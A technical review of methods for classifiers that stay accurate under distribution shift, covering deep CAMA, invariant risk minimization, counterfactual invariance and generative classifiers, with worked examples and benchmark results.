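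The main image experiments use MNIST digits moved vertically or horizontally by increasing amounts. The comparison model is an ordinary discriminative network with four hidden layers. Training this network on one direction of movement made it worse on the other, and Zhang and colleagues checked whether its design was the cause. A wider network overfitted about as much. They also tried a convolutional network, which should tolerate movement better because its layers apply the same small filters across the whole image. Training it on vertical moves clearly made it worse on horizontal ones, but training it on horizontal moves made little difference to vertical ones. Adding images altered by whitening, which removes correlations between pixels, reduced accuracy on both kinds of movement.

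Trained on clean digits alone, deep CAMA did only slightly better than the ordinary network on digits moved vertically. Zhang and colleagues say they do not claim that generative models are more robust without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unlabelled digits moved in the same direction as the test digits clearly raised accuracy. Fine-tuning on vertical moves left accuracy on horizontal ones almost unchanged, whereas adapting the ordinary network to one direction had made it worse on the other.

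Zhang and colleagues varied the share of moved test images used for fine-tuning from none to all. They found that 1%, or about 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, was enough to learn the vertical movement. Their other movement experiments used half of the moved test images by default.

They also trained deep CAMA on a mixture of clean digits and digits moved by up to half the frame. Accuracy improved for the direction of movement in the training data and held up for the other direction. Fine-tuning helped further, especially with large movements.

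These results do not show that deep CAMA's advantage comes from separating M from Z. At the reviewers' request, Zhang and colleagues added two related models that also have latent variables but classify discriminatively. On vertical moves, both came close to deep CAMA without fine-tuning. The reviewer who had asked for the comparison suggested giving these models the same fine-tuning, which would show whether the causal split adds anything to the benefit of seeing the test images. Another reviewer expected a discriminative network trained on both directions to handle both. Such training would not help with unforeseen manipulations, which deep CAMA is meant to handle, but it takes less work when engineers know what to expect.

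### Measurements with parents, children and co-parents

Images have an unusually simple graph, since every cause points at the same input. In a medical record, some measurements may be causes of the diagnosis and others effects of it. Zhang and colleagues extended deep CAMA to such data by dividing the observed variables into three groups. The parents A are direct causes of Y, the children X are its direct effects, and the co-parents C are other observed causes of those effects. Together these three groups form the Markov blanket of Y, which contains all the information in the observed variables that is relevant to predicting it. The model becomes

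p(x,y,z,m,a,c) = p(a) · p(c) · p(z) · p(m) · p(y|a) · p(x|y,c,z,m)

Averaging over Z and M leaves p(x|y,c), and Bayes' rule then gives

p(y|a,x,c) = p(a) · p(c) · p(y|a) · p(x|y,c) / Σ_y′ p(a) · p(c) · p(y′|a) · p(x|y′,c)

Since p(a) and p(c) do not depend on the label, they cancel:

p(y|a,x,c) = p(y|a) · p(x|y,c) / Σ_y′ p(y′|a) · p(x|y′,c)

The prediction rule no longer contains p(c), so it stays correct when someone changes how common each value of C is, or sets C from outside, as long as p(y|a) and p(x|y,c) remain correct.

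Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a test can come out high or low. With an old device, the result is high for 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. With a new device, the figures are 90% and 60%. The device is a co-parent, because it affects the test result but not the disease. After a high result, the probability of disease is 0.8 with the old device and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 with the new one, regardless of how many patients are tested on each. If a classifier ignores the device, the probability depends on the mix of devices, falling from 0.77 when 10% of patients are tested on the new device to 0.61 when 90% are.

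Zhang and colleagues contrast this with discriminative networks, which take A, C and X together as input and so, they argue, fail to use the invariant mechanisms. But such a network is trained to estimate p(y|a,x,c), the quantity that stays valid. With enough examples covering every relevant value of C, it could learn the same rule. The generative version's advantage must come from learning more from few examples or from extending better to values of C outside the training range.

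The experiments on measurement data test both possibilities at once. Zhang and colleagues found no real data set with a known causal graph, so they generated 1,000 examples, using 450 for training, 50 for validation and 500 for testing. Y had five classes, five parent variables, five co-parents and ten children. Each child was a quadratic function of Y and the co-parents, plus noise. They then shifted the values of selected variables up or down, as might happen if two hospitals used different standards for rating pain.

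Shifting the co-parents, and letting the children change accordingly, drastically reduced the ordinary network's accuracy but affected deep CAMA's much less. When only the children were shifted, deep CAMA was again much more robust, even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved it further without lowering accuracy on unshifted data. The co-parent result is some evidence that a learned mechanism can extend to new conditions better than a learned posterior, which the derivation had left open. However, the result comes from smooth, artificial functions and a small training set, both of which suit the generative model.

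Zhang and colleagues also tested the model with wrong graphs. In one test they labelled some of the children as co-parents. This lowers accuracy because the model treats a co-parent as independent of the label, so it discards the information that variable gives about Y on its own. Deep CAMA still did better than the ordinary network when the mistake was not too severe. In a harsher test they swapped children with co-parents. With one pair swapped, performance stayed close to that with the correct graph, but robustness became much worse as the number of swaps grew. These tests suggest that small mistakes in a graph are tolerable, at least when the rest of it is exactly right.

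Later work relaxes the requirement that Y's own mechanism stays fixed. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) looks for a part of the prediction rule that still holds when that mechanism changes too. On data from a light tunnel, a physical apparatus, the variables its method ranked highly were often the children and co-parents that the theory predicts. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) applies the Markov blanket to latent variables behind the input and allows their mechanisms to differ between settings.

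### Natural images and adversarial noise

Deep CAMA's only test on natural photographs was to distinguish airplanes from frogs, two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. Zhang and colleagues chose this easier task because classifiers based on variational autoencoders got fewer than half of the images right with all ten classes. Deep CAMA reached 88.85% accuracy on unaltered images, against 95.60% for a discriminative convolutional network with twice as many channels, so it made about two and a half times as many errors.

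This test used adversarial noise instead of moved objects or new backgrounds. Adversarial noise consists of small pixel changes computed to make a classifier fail. Deep CAMA was significantly more robust to the noise than the convolutional network, and fine-tuning added another 5 to 8 percentage points in most cases, though not against the strongest version of one attack. On MNIST, fine-tuning added 20 to 40 points.

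Zhang and colleagues warn that adversarial noise may not be a valid intervention. An attacker chooses the noise according to the label and the classifier, whereas the model assumes that M does not depend on Y. The noise may even change the correct label. The meta-reviewer was concerned that deep CAMA might seem robust only because it was not very accurate to begin with, since more accurate models may also be more fragile.

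Later results partly address that concern. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a separate group, tested deep CAMA on all ten classes. Deep CAMA scored 32.19% on unaltered images and an average of 12.15% under three attacks, where guessing would give 10%. The paper's own model, also called CausalDiff, scored 90.23% and 86.39%. Like deep CAMA, it separates causes of the image that matter for the label from those that do not, but it uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. A causal generative classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust to attack. However, most of the improvement probably comes from the stronger generator, because a diffusion classifier without the causal split scored 89.85% and 82.38% in the same comparison.

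Other successors have also focused on adversarial noise. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) keeps the graph with Y, Z and M but gives the classifier features from a pretrained network as well as the image. This line of work has made the approach practical for small photographs, but it is still unclear how well deep CAMA's design handles a new position or background in such images.

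### When the label and the nuisance factor are correlated in training

In the clean training data, M has a single value, so it cannot be correlated with anything. The manipulations in deep CAMA's experiments, apart from the adversarial noise, do not depend on the class either, and the synthetic co-parents are independent of Y. The tests with moved digits and shifted measurements therefore check how deep CAMA handles unseen values of a nuisance factor, a change that Ye and colleagues measure as diversity shift. These tests do not show whether deep CAMA can ignore a spurious correlation, such as cows nearly always appearing on grass.

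There is reason to doubt that it would. An intervention on M cuts the link between M and Y, so a model with independent causes is right for the new data. But the model learns from the training data, where the link is intact. Since M is latent, what it represents depends on training, and the independent prior favours the wrong representation.

In the earlier example with shape and colour, colour agrees with the label in 90% of images. If M represents colour, as intended, then with independent priors and equally common colours the model gives each of the four combinations of label and colour a probability of 0.25. This fits the training data badly, because the two matching combinations have a probability of 0.45 each there and the other two 0.05 each. If M instead represents whether the colour agrees with the label, it is 1 in 90% of images whatever the label is, so it is independent of Y.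 The decoder can then compute the colour from the label and M, and the model reproduces the training probabilities exactly. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the combinations in the training data is about 1.44 times that of the intended model.

Maximum likelihood therefore selects the version in which colour is partly an effect of the label. For an image with shape 0 and colour 1, averaging over that M gives the training posterior of 0.69 for label 1, not the intervention posterior of 0.20. The classifier relies on colour, even though the nuisance factor and the label are independent in its graph.

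*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that if the true factors are correlated, a model with an independent prior that keeps them separate can never reach the best possible likelihood, so training favours a model that mixes them. In the paper's example, a model that separated foot size from body height would also generate people with combinations of the two that never occur in the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) adds that independent priors are not enough to separate factors even in easier cases. Normalizing flows, another type of generative model, are under the same pressure towards independence and generally do not separate factors. Variational autoencoders do better because of how their encoders work, but mainly on synthetic data with well-separated factors. They fail when the factors are dependent.

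Liu and colleagues criticize deep CAMA for assuming that the manipulation and the label are independent. They also object that its fine-tuning changes the mechanism from M to X, when causal invariance implies that only the distribution of the causes should change. Their own model learns a joint prior for the factor that determines the label and the factor that does not, so it can represent a correlation between them in the training data. One version replaces that prior with one that treats the two factors as independent when predicting in a new setting.

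Liu and colleagues tested this on MNIST images of 0s and 1s. In the training data, they moved the 0s about five pixels to one side and the 1s about five pixels to the other, so position almost determined the label. On centred test digits, ordinary training scored 42.9%, worse than guessing, while their basic model scored 81.4% and the version with the independent prior 82.6%. When the test digits moved at random, the scores were 47.8%, 61.7% and 62.3%. The independent prior added at most 1.2 points, so nearly all of the gain over ordinary training came from how the model had learned from the correlated data. A further version that also used unlabelled test images reached 97.6% on centred digits and 72.0% on randomly moved ones. Liu and colleagues did not test Deep CAMA on this kind of correlation.

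## The case for learning features that stay predictive across environments

When training data are pooled, a learner can't tell which correlations are likely to break. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that engineers often create this problem. The handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but the dataset's makers shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes. If they had kept the groups separate, a learner could have checked which relations between image and label held in all of them.

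The second position is to keep the environments separate and use only the invariant features. This requires only labelled examples and a record of which environment each one came from, whereas deep CAMA needs a model that generates images, a causal graph and a record of the nuisance factor. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, that difference shows that grass is an unreliable feature, even if nobody had thought of grass as a problem. Arjovsky and colleagues add that some stable laws are hard to draw as a causal graph. For example, the ideal gas law holds in every experiment, but it is unclear which of pressure, volume and temperature causes which.

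### Testing sets of observed variables

The approach began as a way to discover causes. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) assume that the distribution of Y given all of its direct causes stays the same when people intervene on other variables but not on Y. This is a modularity assumption too, but it covers only the mechanism that produces Y.

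Their method, invariant causal prediction, turns that consequence into a search:

1. For every subset S of the observed variables, test whether Y depends on S in the same way in every environment. In the linear version, this means the same coefficients and the same distribution of noise.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α the method reports only direct causes. This is because the true set of causes is one of the subsets tested, and it survives with probability at least 1 − α. The method reports only the variables common to all surviving subsets, so when the true set survives, every reported variable belongs to it. The user does not need to know which variables the interventions affected, as long as Y was not one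 of them. The method is conservative, and it reports no variables when there is only one environment.

The method does not carry over easily to images. It tests subsets of variables, and twenty variables already have more than a million subsets. A single pixel is also not a meaningful cause of anything. Anticausal prediction is another difficulty. In the example with shape and colour, the subset containing only shape passes the test, but so does the empty subset if both labels are equally common in every environment. These two subsets share no variables, so the method would report nothing. That is correct, since neither shape nor colour causes the digit, but it does not help classify the digit.

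### From testing to learning

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, learns the features instead of choosing among given variables. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. The objective is

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

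The constraint requires a single classifier to be optimal in every environment, given those features. For the usual losses, this means the average label for a given feature value, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], is the same in every environment where that value occurs. A constant feature would satisfy the constraint when label frequencies are stable, but it predicts badly, so the first line rules it out in favour of shape.

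An example with numerical variables shows how IRM's constraint differs from earlier methods. Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. A regression of Y on X₁ has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on X₂ has a coefficient of 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second, and the coefficients of a regression on both variables also change. IRM therefore keeps X₁. Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ because the residual variance differs between the environments. Minimizing the worst training loss does not select X₁ either, because Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments, and X₂ is a strong predictor in both.

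The full objective is hard to solve because each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own. One could penalize the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment, but this penalty behaves badly. As Φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, so the penalty jumps at the very point where the feature disappears. The practical version, IRMv1, avoids this by letting Φ produce the prediction itself and fixing w at the number 1:

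minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Here w only multiplies the network's output. The gradient is the slope of the loss in environment e with respect to w, at w = 1. A negative slope means that more confident predictions would lower the loss in that environment, and a positive slope means that less confident ones would. A slope of zero means that the confidence is right on average. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

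### Shape and colour in two environments

Suppose shape agrees with Y in 80% of images in every environment, while colour agrees with Y in 90% of images in the first environment and 70% in the second. The two environments are equally large, and both labels are equally common.

| Feature | p(Y=1 given that the feature is 1), first environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.8 | 0.8 |
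| Colour | 0.9 | 0.7 |

One classifier can be optimal for shape in both environments, but no classifier can be optimal for colour in both. The gradient penalty detects the same difference. Let the network output t when the feature is 1 and −t when it is 0, where t is the log-odds of label 1. If σ(t) is the probability that the network gives to the label the feature indicates, and a is how often that label is correct, the slope of the usual logistic loss at w = 1 works out as

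slope = t · (σ(t) − a)

For shape, setting t = log 4 ≈ 1.39 gives σ(t) = 0.8, and the slope is zero in both environments. Colour is also right 80% of the time in the pooled data, so ERM on colour alone would choose the same t. Its slopes are 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.14 in the first environment and +0.14 in the second. These cancel in the pooled average, so ERM leaves t unchanged. IRMv1 penalizes colour because it squares each slope before adding them, and the squares do not cancel.

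ERM would use both features equally, because together they give an average loss of 0.374, against 0.500 for shape alone. The slopes of this classifier are only −0.065 and +0.065, so λ has to exceed about 30 for shape alone to have the lower IRMv1 objective. If colour later agrees with the label in only 10% of images, shape is still right 80% of the time, while the ERM classifier is right 45% of the time if it picks at random when the features conflict.

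On coloured MNIST, IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test, compared with test scores of 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for a model trained on grey images. IRM therefore achieved most of the improvement over ERM that would have come from knowing in advance to ignore colour.

However, a slope of zero is a weaker condition than invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether a predictor that is not invariant could satisfy both parts of the objective. One can, as a small change to the example shows. Let shape agree with Y in 90% of images, code the labels as +1 and −1, and use squared error. Consider a predictor whose output always takes its sign from shape, with a size of 0.96 when colour agrees with shape and 0.29 when it does not. Its penalty is zero in both environments and its average loss is 0.30, against 0.36 for the best predictor that uses shape alone,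 so it scores better under IRMv1. It violates the full IRM constraint because its confidence depends on colour. When colour agrees with the label in only 10% of images, it still gives the right label 90% of the time, but its loss rises to 0.76. Adding environments with other colour frequencies would not increase its penalty, because its slope is zero at all of them.

### When the label causes the input

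Shape passed the test partly because both labels were equally common in both environments. In anticausal prediction, p(y|feature) changes with the label frequencies even if the mechanism is stable. Suppose label 1 makes up a fifth of the second environment. An image with shape 1 in that environment has label 1 with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5, instead of 0.8. IRM's constraint would reject shape, even though labels still produce shapes in the same way. For anticausal problems, IRM therefore needs stable label frequencies as well as a stable mechanism.

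Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a different requirement. Let X(m) be the input that would have arisen if M had been m and nothing else had been different. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if changing M alone never changes its output:

f(X(m)) = f(X(m′)) for all values m and m′

Nobody observes both versions of the same input, so Veitch and colleagues derive a consequence that ordinary data can reveal. When the label causes the input, the prediction must be independent of M given Y:

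f(X) ⊥ M | Y

Shape meets this condition, because 80% of the images with label 1 have shape 1 whatever their colour. Colour does not meet it, because colour is M. The condition compares only examples with the same label, so it does not depend on how common each label is. Veitch and colleagues train for it by adding a penalty on the difference between the output distributions for different values of M within each label. This method needs only one environment but, unlike IRM, requires a record of M for every training example.

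This approach also requires some causal knowledge. If the input causes the label and a common cause links the label to M, the prediction must be independent of M without conditioning on the label. This condition generally conflicts with independence conditional on the label. Veitch and colleagues tested a penalty for each condition on BERT, a pretrained language model. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews so that the spelling carried information about the rating. Changing the spelling then flipped 1.4% of predictions under the penalty that matched the anticausal structure and at least 2.8% under the other. In another anticausal task, where the sentiment of a review was the nuisance factor, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

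Meeting the condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose each image has a background texture that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of everything else, and a classifier outputs 1 when texture and colour differ and 0 otherwise. This classifier is useless for prediction, but it satisfies the condition because its output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either colour and either label. Recolouring an image still changes the output every time, even though the distribution of outputs stays the same.

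For anticausal data, Veitch and colleagues prove that the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of any such predictor after the link between Y and M changes. The proof assumes that the causal graph and the label frequencies p(y) stay the same. A predictor outside this class may do better, because counterfactual invariance excludes any part of the input that M influences, even if that part is useful in every environment.

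*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the condition to text from several sources. In one example, a hospital first selects notes that are likely to mention substance abuse and later switches to ordinary clinical notes. A classifier that recognizes the hospital's style will then predict substance abuse too often. Tan and colleagues' approach requires the source of each training example and a stable p(y). They report that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline.

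When nobody has recorded M, using the environment in its place can select the wrong features, because a feature can have the same distribution given Y in every training environment and still fail in a new one. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) gives an example. The label is 1 when a hidden quantity c is at least 0, and the input consists of x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a. The offset a is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, but c is lower by 1 on average within each class in the second environment. The two changes cancel, so x₁ lies between 2 and 4 for every positive example and between −1 and 1 for every negative one in both environments. A classifier that uses x₁ is right every time in training, but only 62.5% of the time in a new environment where a is 0. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c, so a classifier that uses it is always right. IRM would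 also accept x₁, since p(y|x₁) is the same in both training environments.

### How many environments the method needs

Two environments were enough to expose colour, but real photographs differ in lighting, background, camera and much else. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance in the training environments extends to all environments if there are at least

d − r + d/r

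training environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways. Here d is the number of input dimensions and r the number of independent features that Φ keeps. With 100 dimensions, this comes to 199 environments if Φ keeps one feature and 52 if it keeps 50. They call the result pessimistic, since two environments often sufficed in their experiments, and they could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear models.

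Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for classification. In their model, the label produces some features whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, and d_e environmental features whose distribution varies between them. The input is a function of both sets of features. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not a shortage of examples.

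If that function is linear and the number of environments exceeds d_e, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor. With d_e environments or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training loss than the best invariant one. Colour is a single environmental feature, so two environments are enough in the example. A photograph could have hundreds of such features, and few data sets come from hundreds of distinct environments.

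Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear result is more troubling for images. They construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the invariant one on the training environments and is nearly optimal under the penalized objective. But in any environment sufficiently different from those, it behaves like the ERM solution on nearly all inputs. If the environmental correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The penalty cannot prevent this because it measures invariance only on inputs that occur in training. They prove that such a predictor exists but not that training a neural network will find it. Even so, a small penalty in training does not guarantee invariance elsewhere. They extend the result to several later alternatives to IRM.

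More training environments do not always help. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) considers a label that the invariant feature determines completely, as an animal's shape normally determines its species. A classifier can then give a small weight to the spurious feature and still make no errors in any training environment. If the loss counts errors, this classifier satisfies the IRM constraint however many training environments there are. But if the spurious feature later takes a much larger value than it did in training, it can outweigh the invariant feature despite its small weight.

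Label noise may help explain IRM's success on coloured MNIST, where a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. Because of the noise, colour carries information about the label that shape lacks, and relying on colour has a detectable effect that differs between environments. Ahuja and colleagues cite earlier work in which IRM did no better than ERM on a version without label noise, and they expect most data sets with human labels to resemble that version. To address this, they combine invariance with an information bottleneck, which penalises the amount of information the features carry and so discourages features the classifier does not need. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success in linear classification of this kind if the invariant features take values outside their training range.

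The number of examples in each environment matters too. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement for ordinary pooled training, not IRM. With E environments and a target error ε, the number of examples per environment should be at least

A / (ε²E) + B / ε

where A and B depend mainly on the loss, the complexity of the classifier and the desired confidence. More environments reduce the first term, while the second is a floor that no number of environments can lower. However, the proof assumes that one classifier fitted to all environments has a training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each. The opposite is true in general. If two environments label the same inputs in opposite ways, a single classifier is wrong half the time on average, however many examples it has. The formula is therefore not a reliable guide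 to collecting data when environments disagree. Zheng's bound for new environments also contains a term for their distance from the training environments, which additional data from the old ones do not reduce.

### Three kinds of shortcut in text

Earlier tests of IRM on language had given mixed results, and Grunenwald and colleagues asked whether the origin of the spurious correlation explained them. They created three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the label determines which word is inserted, so a particular word might appear in most positive examples. In the second, an unobserved common cause affects both the label and the inserted word. In the third, the correlation comes from a filter like the one that kept mostly long romances and short thrillers.

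They applied each to three data sets: Amazon book reviews labelled as helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four subjects (AG News), and film descriptions labelled as thriller or romance (IMDB). They treated the first two tasks as causal and the third as anticausal. A frozen pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers. ERM and IRM both trained a single linear layer on these features and differed only in their training objective.

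For the inserted label words and the filter, the shortcut agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test. For the common cause, the inserted word did not match the cause in 1% of examples in one training environment, 10% in the other and all of them in the test. The table gives accuracy on data like the training set and on the reversed test.

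| Source of the shortcut | Data set | ERM, like training | IRM, like training | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Amazon | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label | AG News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label | IMDB | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Common cause | Amazon | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Common cause | AG News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
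| Common cause | IMDB | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Filter | Amazon | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Filter | AG News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Filter | IMDB | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

In all nine cases, IRM did better on the reversed test and worse on data like the training set, regardless of where the shortcut came from. But the conditions favoured IRM, because the two training environments differed in the correlation that the test reversed. The class proportions were also constant, which IRM requires for the film descriptions.

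Grunenwald and colleagues then made the training environments more alike. When the shortcut was equally strong in both, IRM had no instability to detect and behaved like ERM. A small difference in the shortcut's strength was often enough for IRM to start discarding it, and accuracy on the reversed test tended to rise as the difference grew. This is encouraging because natural environments may differ only slightly, but the experimenters varied only the shortcut.

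Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on out-of-distribution data, which would not be available before deployment, so their results look somewhat better than a user could expect. Some results from the search also fit poorly with their statement that IRM consistently beat ERM. For shortcuts from a common cause, ERM had the higher out-of-distribution accuracy at every level of label noise on all three data sets. When the label determined the shortcut and there was no label noise, ERM scored 80.7% on AG News, against 73.3% for IRM with the chosen λ. IRM remained well ahead on the other two data sets without noise, so the problem that Ahuja and colleagues describe does not arise everywhere.

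Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. In one, classifiers identified people's professions from short biographies, in which gender is a natural clue. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the gender typical of their profession, then reversed the association in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar descriptions, where gender is a more useful clue. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

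In the other experiment, they added the names of actors to film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. Over the whole test set, IRM with the strong penalty scored 70.4% and ERM 73.9%. A weaker penalty did slightly better than ERM overall, at 74.5%, but left the classifier much more dependent on the names.

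## The case for generative classifiers without a causal graph

To find invariant features, a learner needs either several different environments or a record of the nuisance factor. Li and colleagues use neither, and their models have no separate nuisance variable like the M in deep CAMA. They fit p(x|y) to ordinary labelled data and classify by Bayes' rule. They argue that if most water birds appear in front of water, a discriminative network can fit most of its training labels from the background, which brings the loss on those images close to zero. A generative model loses likelihood on every part of the image it predicts badly, so it has to learn the bird as well as the water.

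Fisher's discriminant analysis, published in 1936, was a generative classifier. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) traces the later history. In 2001 Ng and Jordan showed that naive Bayes, which treats features as independent given the label, needed less data than its discriminative counterpart. From 2019 researchers built generative classifiers from variational autoencoders, then from normalizing flows and diffusion models. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) turned text-to-image models into classifiers and measured their shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape when its texture suggests a different class. Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, which was a record and close to that of humans. But such models were trained on far more data than an ordinary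 classifier, so Li and colleagues trained theirs from scratch to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

### Scoring an input under each label

For images they use a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise that someone has added to a picture. To classify an image x, the program draws random noise ε and a noise level t, and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

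Here ᾱ_t sets how much of the image remains. The network then estimates the noise from x_t and a candidate label y, and the program averages the squared error over many draws:

error(y) = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖²

A low error means the label helped the network tell the image from the noise, so the program picks the label with the lowest error. It uses this error in place of −log p(x|y), which a diffusion model cannot compute exactly. On the benchmarks with two labels, Li and colleagues used the same 100 noise samples for both.

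For text they use an autoregressive language model, which predicts each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. They replace the usual start-of-text marker with a marker for the label, so that

log p(x|y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

The model scores the text once per label by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the label with the highest total is chosen. Small differences between labels add up. If each of 50 tokens is 2% more probable under "toxic" than under "neutral", the whole comment is 1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as probable under "toxic". Differences add up in the same way for tokens that reveal only the writer's style or subject.

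### Results on five benchmarks

Waterbirds was one of five benchmarks. The task in CelebA is to recognize blond hair in photographs of faces, and few of the blond people are men. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images that shift across regions and over time. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature.

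The discriminative image models were ResNets, a standard convolutional design, in three sizes and with 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The diffusion models used default settings. Li and colleagues selected all models by class-balanced accuracy on data like the training set, since people who deploy a classifier rarely know which shift to expect. They also tested methods for countering spurious correlations without group labels, including Just Train Twice, which retrains with extra copies of the examples a first model misclassified, and class balancing, which samples every label equally often.

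| Benchmark | ERM, like training | Generative, like training | ERM, shifted | Best other baseline, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (worst group) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (worst region, later years) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
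| CivilComments (worst group) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier came first under every shift, but its lead over the best baseline ranged from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to 0.5 on CelebA. Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy after the shift against accuracy before it. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models lie on the same trend line as the discriminative ones, as one would expect if they had only learned the task better. On CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon17, they lie above the line, which is better evidence that they rely less on shortcuts.

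The CivilComments result is harder to interpret because some of the gain in worst-group accuracy may come from a lower threshold for calling a comment toxic. In the training set, 88.7% of comments are neutral, according to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), so a program that called every comment neutral would beat 79.8% on similar data. The rule that Li and colleagues describe for text compares p(x|y) and leaves out p(y). Leaving out p(y) treats the two classes as equally common, which multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.887 / 0.113, or about 8. A classifier that flags more comments gets more of the toxic ones right and more of the neutral ones wrong, whether or not it relies on demographic words.

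### Testing the explanation

If a discriminative model stops learning once a shortcut works, its gradients should shrink on examples that fit the shortcut. Li and colleagues measured the size of the gradient from each example in CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished, while the gradient from minority examples started high and decayed later. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients throughout, and these grew slightly during training. So the generative model kept learning from examples that fit the shortcut. However, a model can always raise the likelihood of a single text slightly, for instance by memorizing its wording, so a persistent gradient doesn't show that the model is learning the features that matter.

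Model size was another possible explanation, because the diffusion network has 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet has 26 million. But larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments the generative model was smaller, with 42 million parameters compared with 67 million.

The cleanest test compared three training objectives on CivilComments, using the same architecture and parameter count for each. A model trained only to predict the label from the text had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. One trained to predict the text and then the label, which means learning p(x) as well as p(y|x), scored 35.4%. The model trained to predict the text given the label scored 61.4%. The improvement therefore came from putting the label first rather than from learning to generate comments. But overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%, so the doubt about the threshold applies here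 too. The 35.7% is also well below the 53.3% that Li and colleagues got from a more conventional discriminative network.

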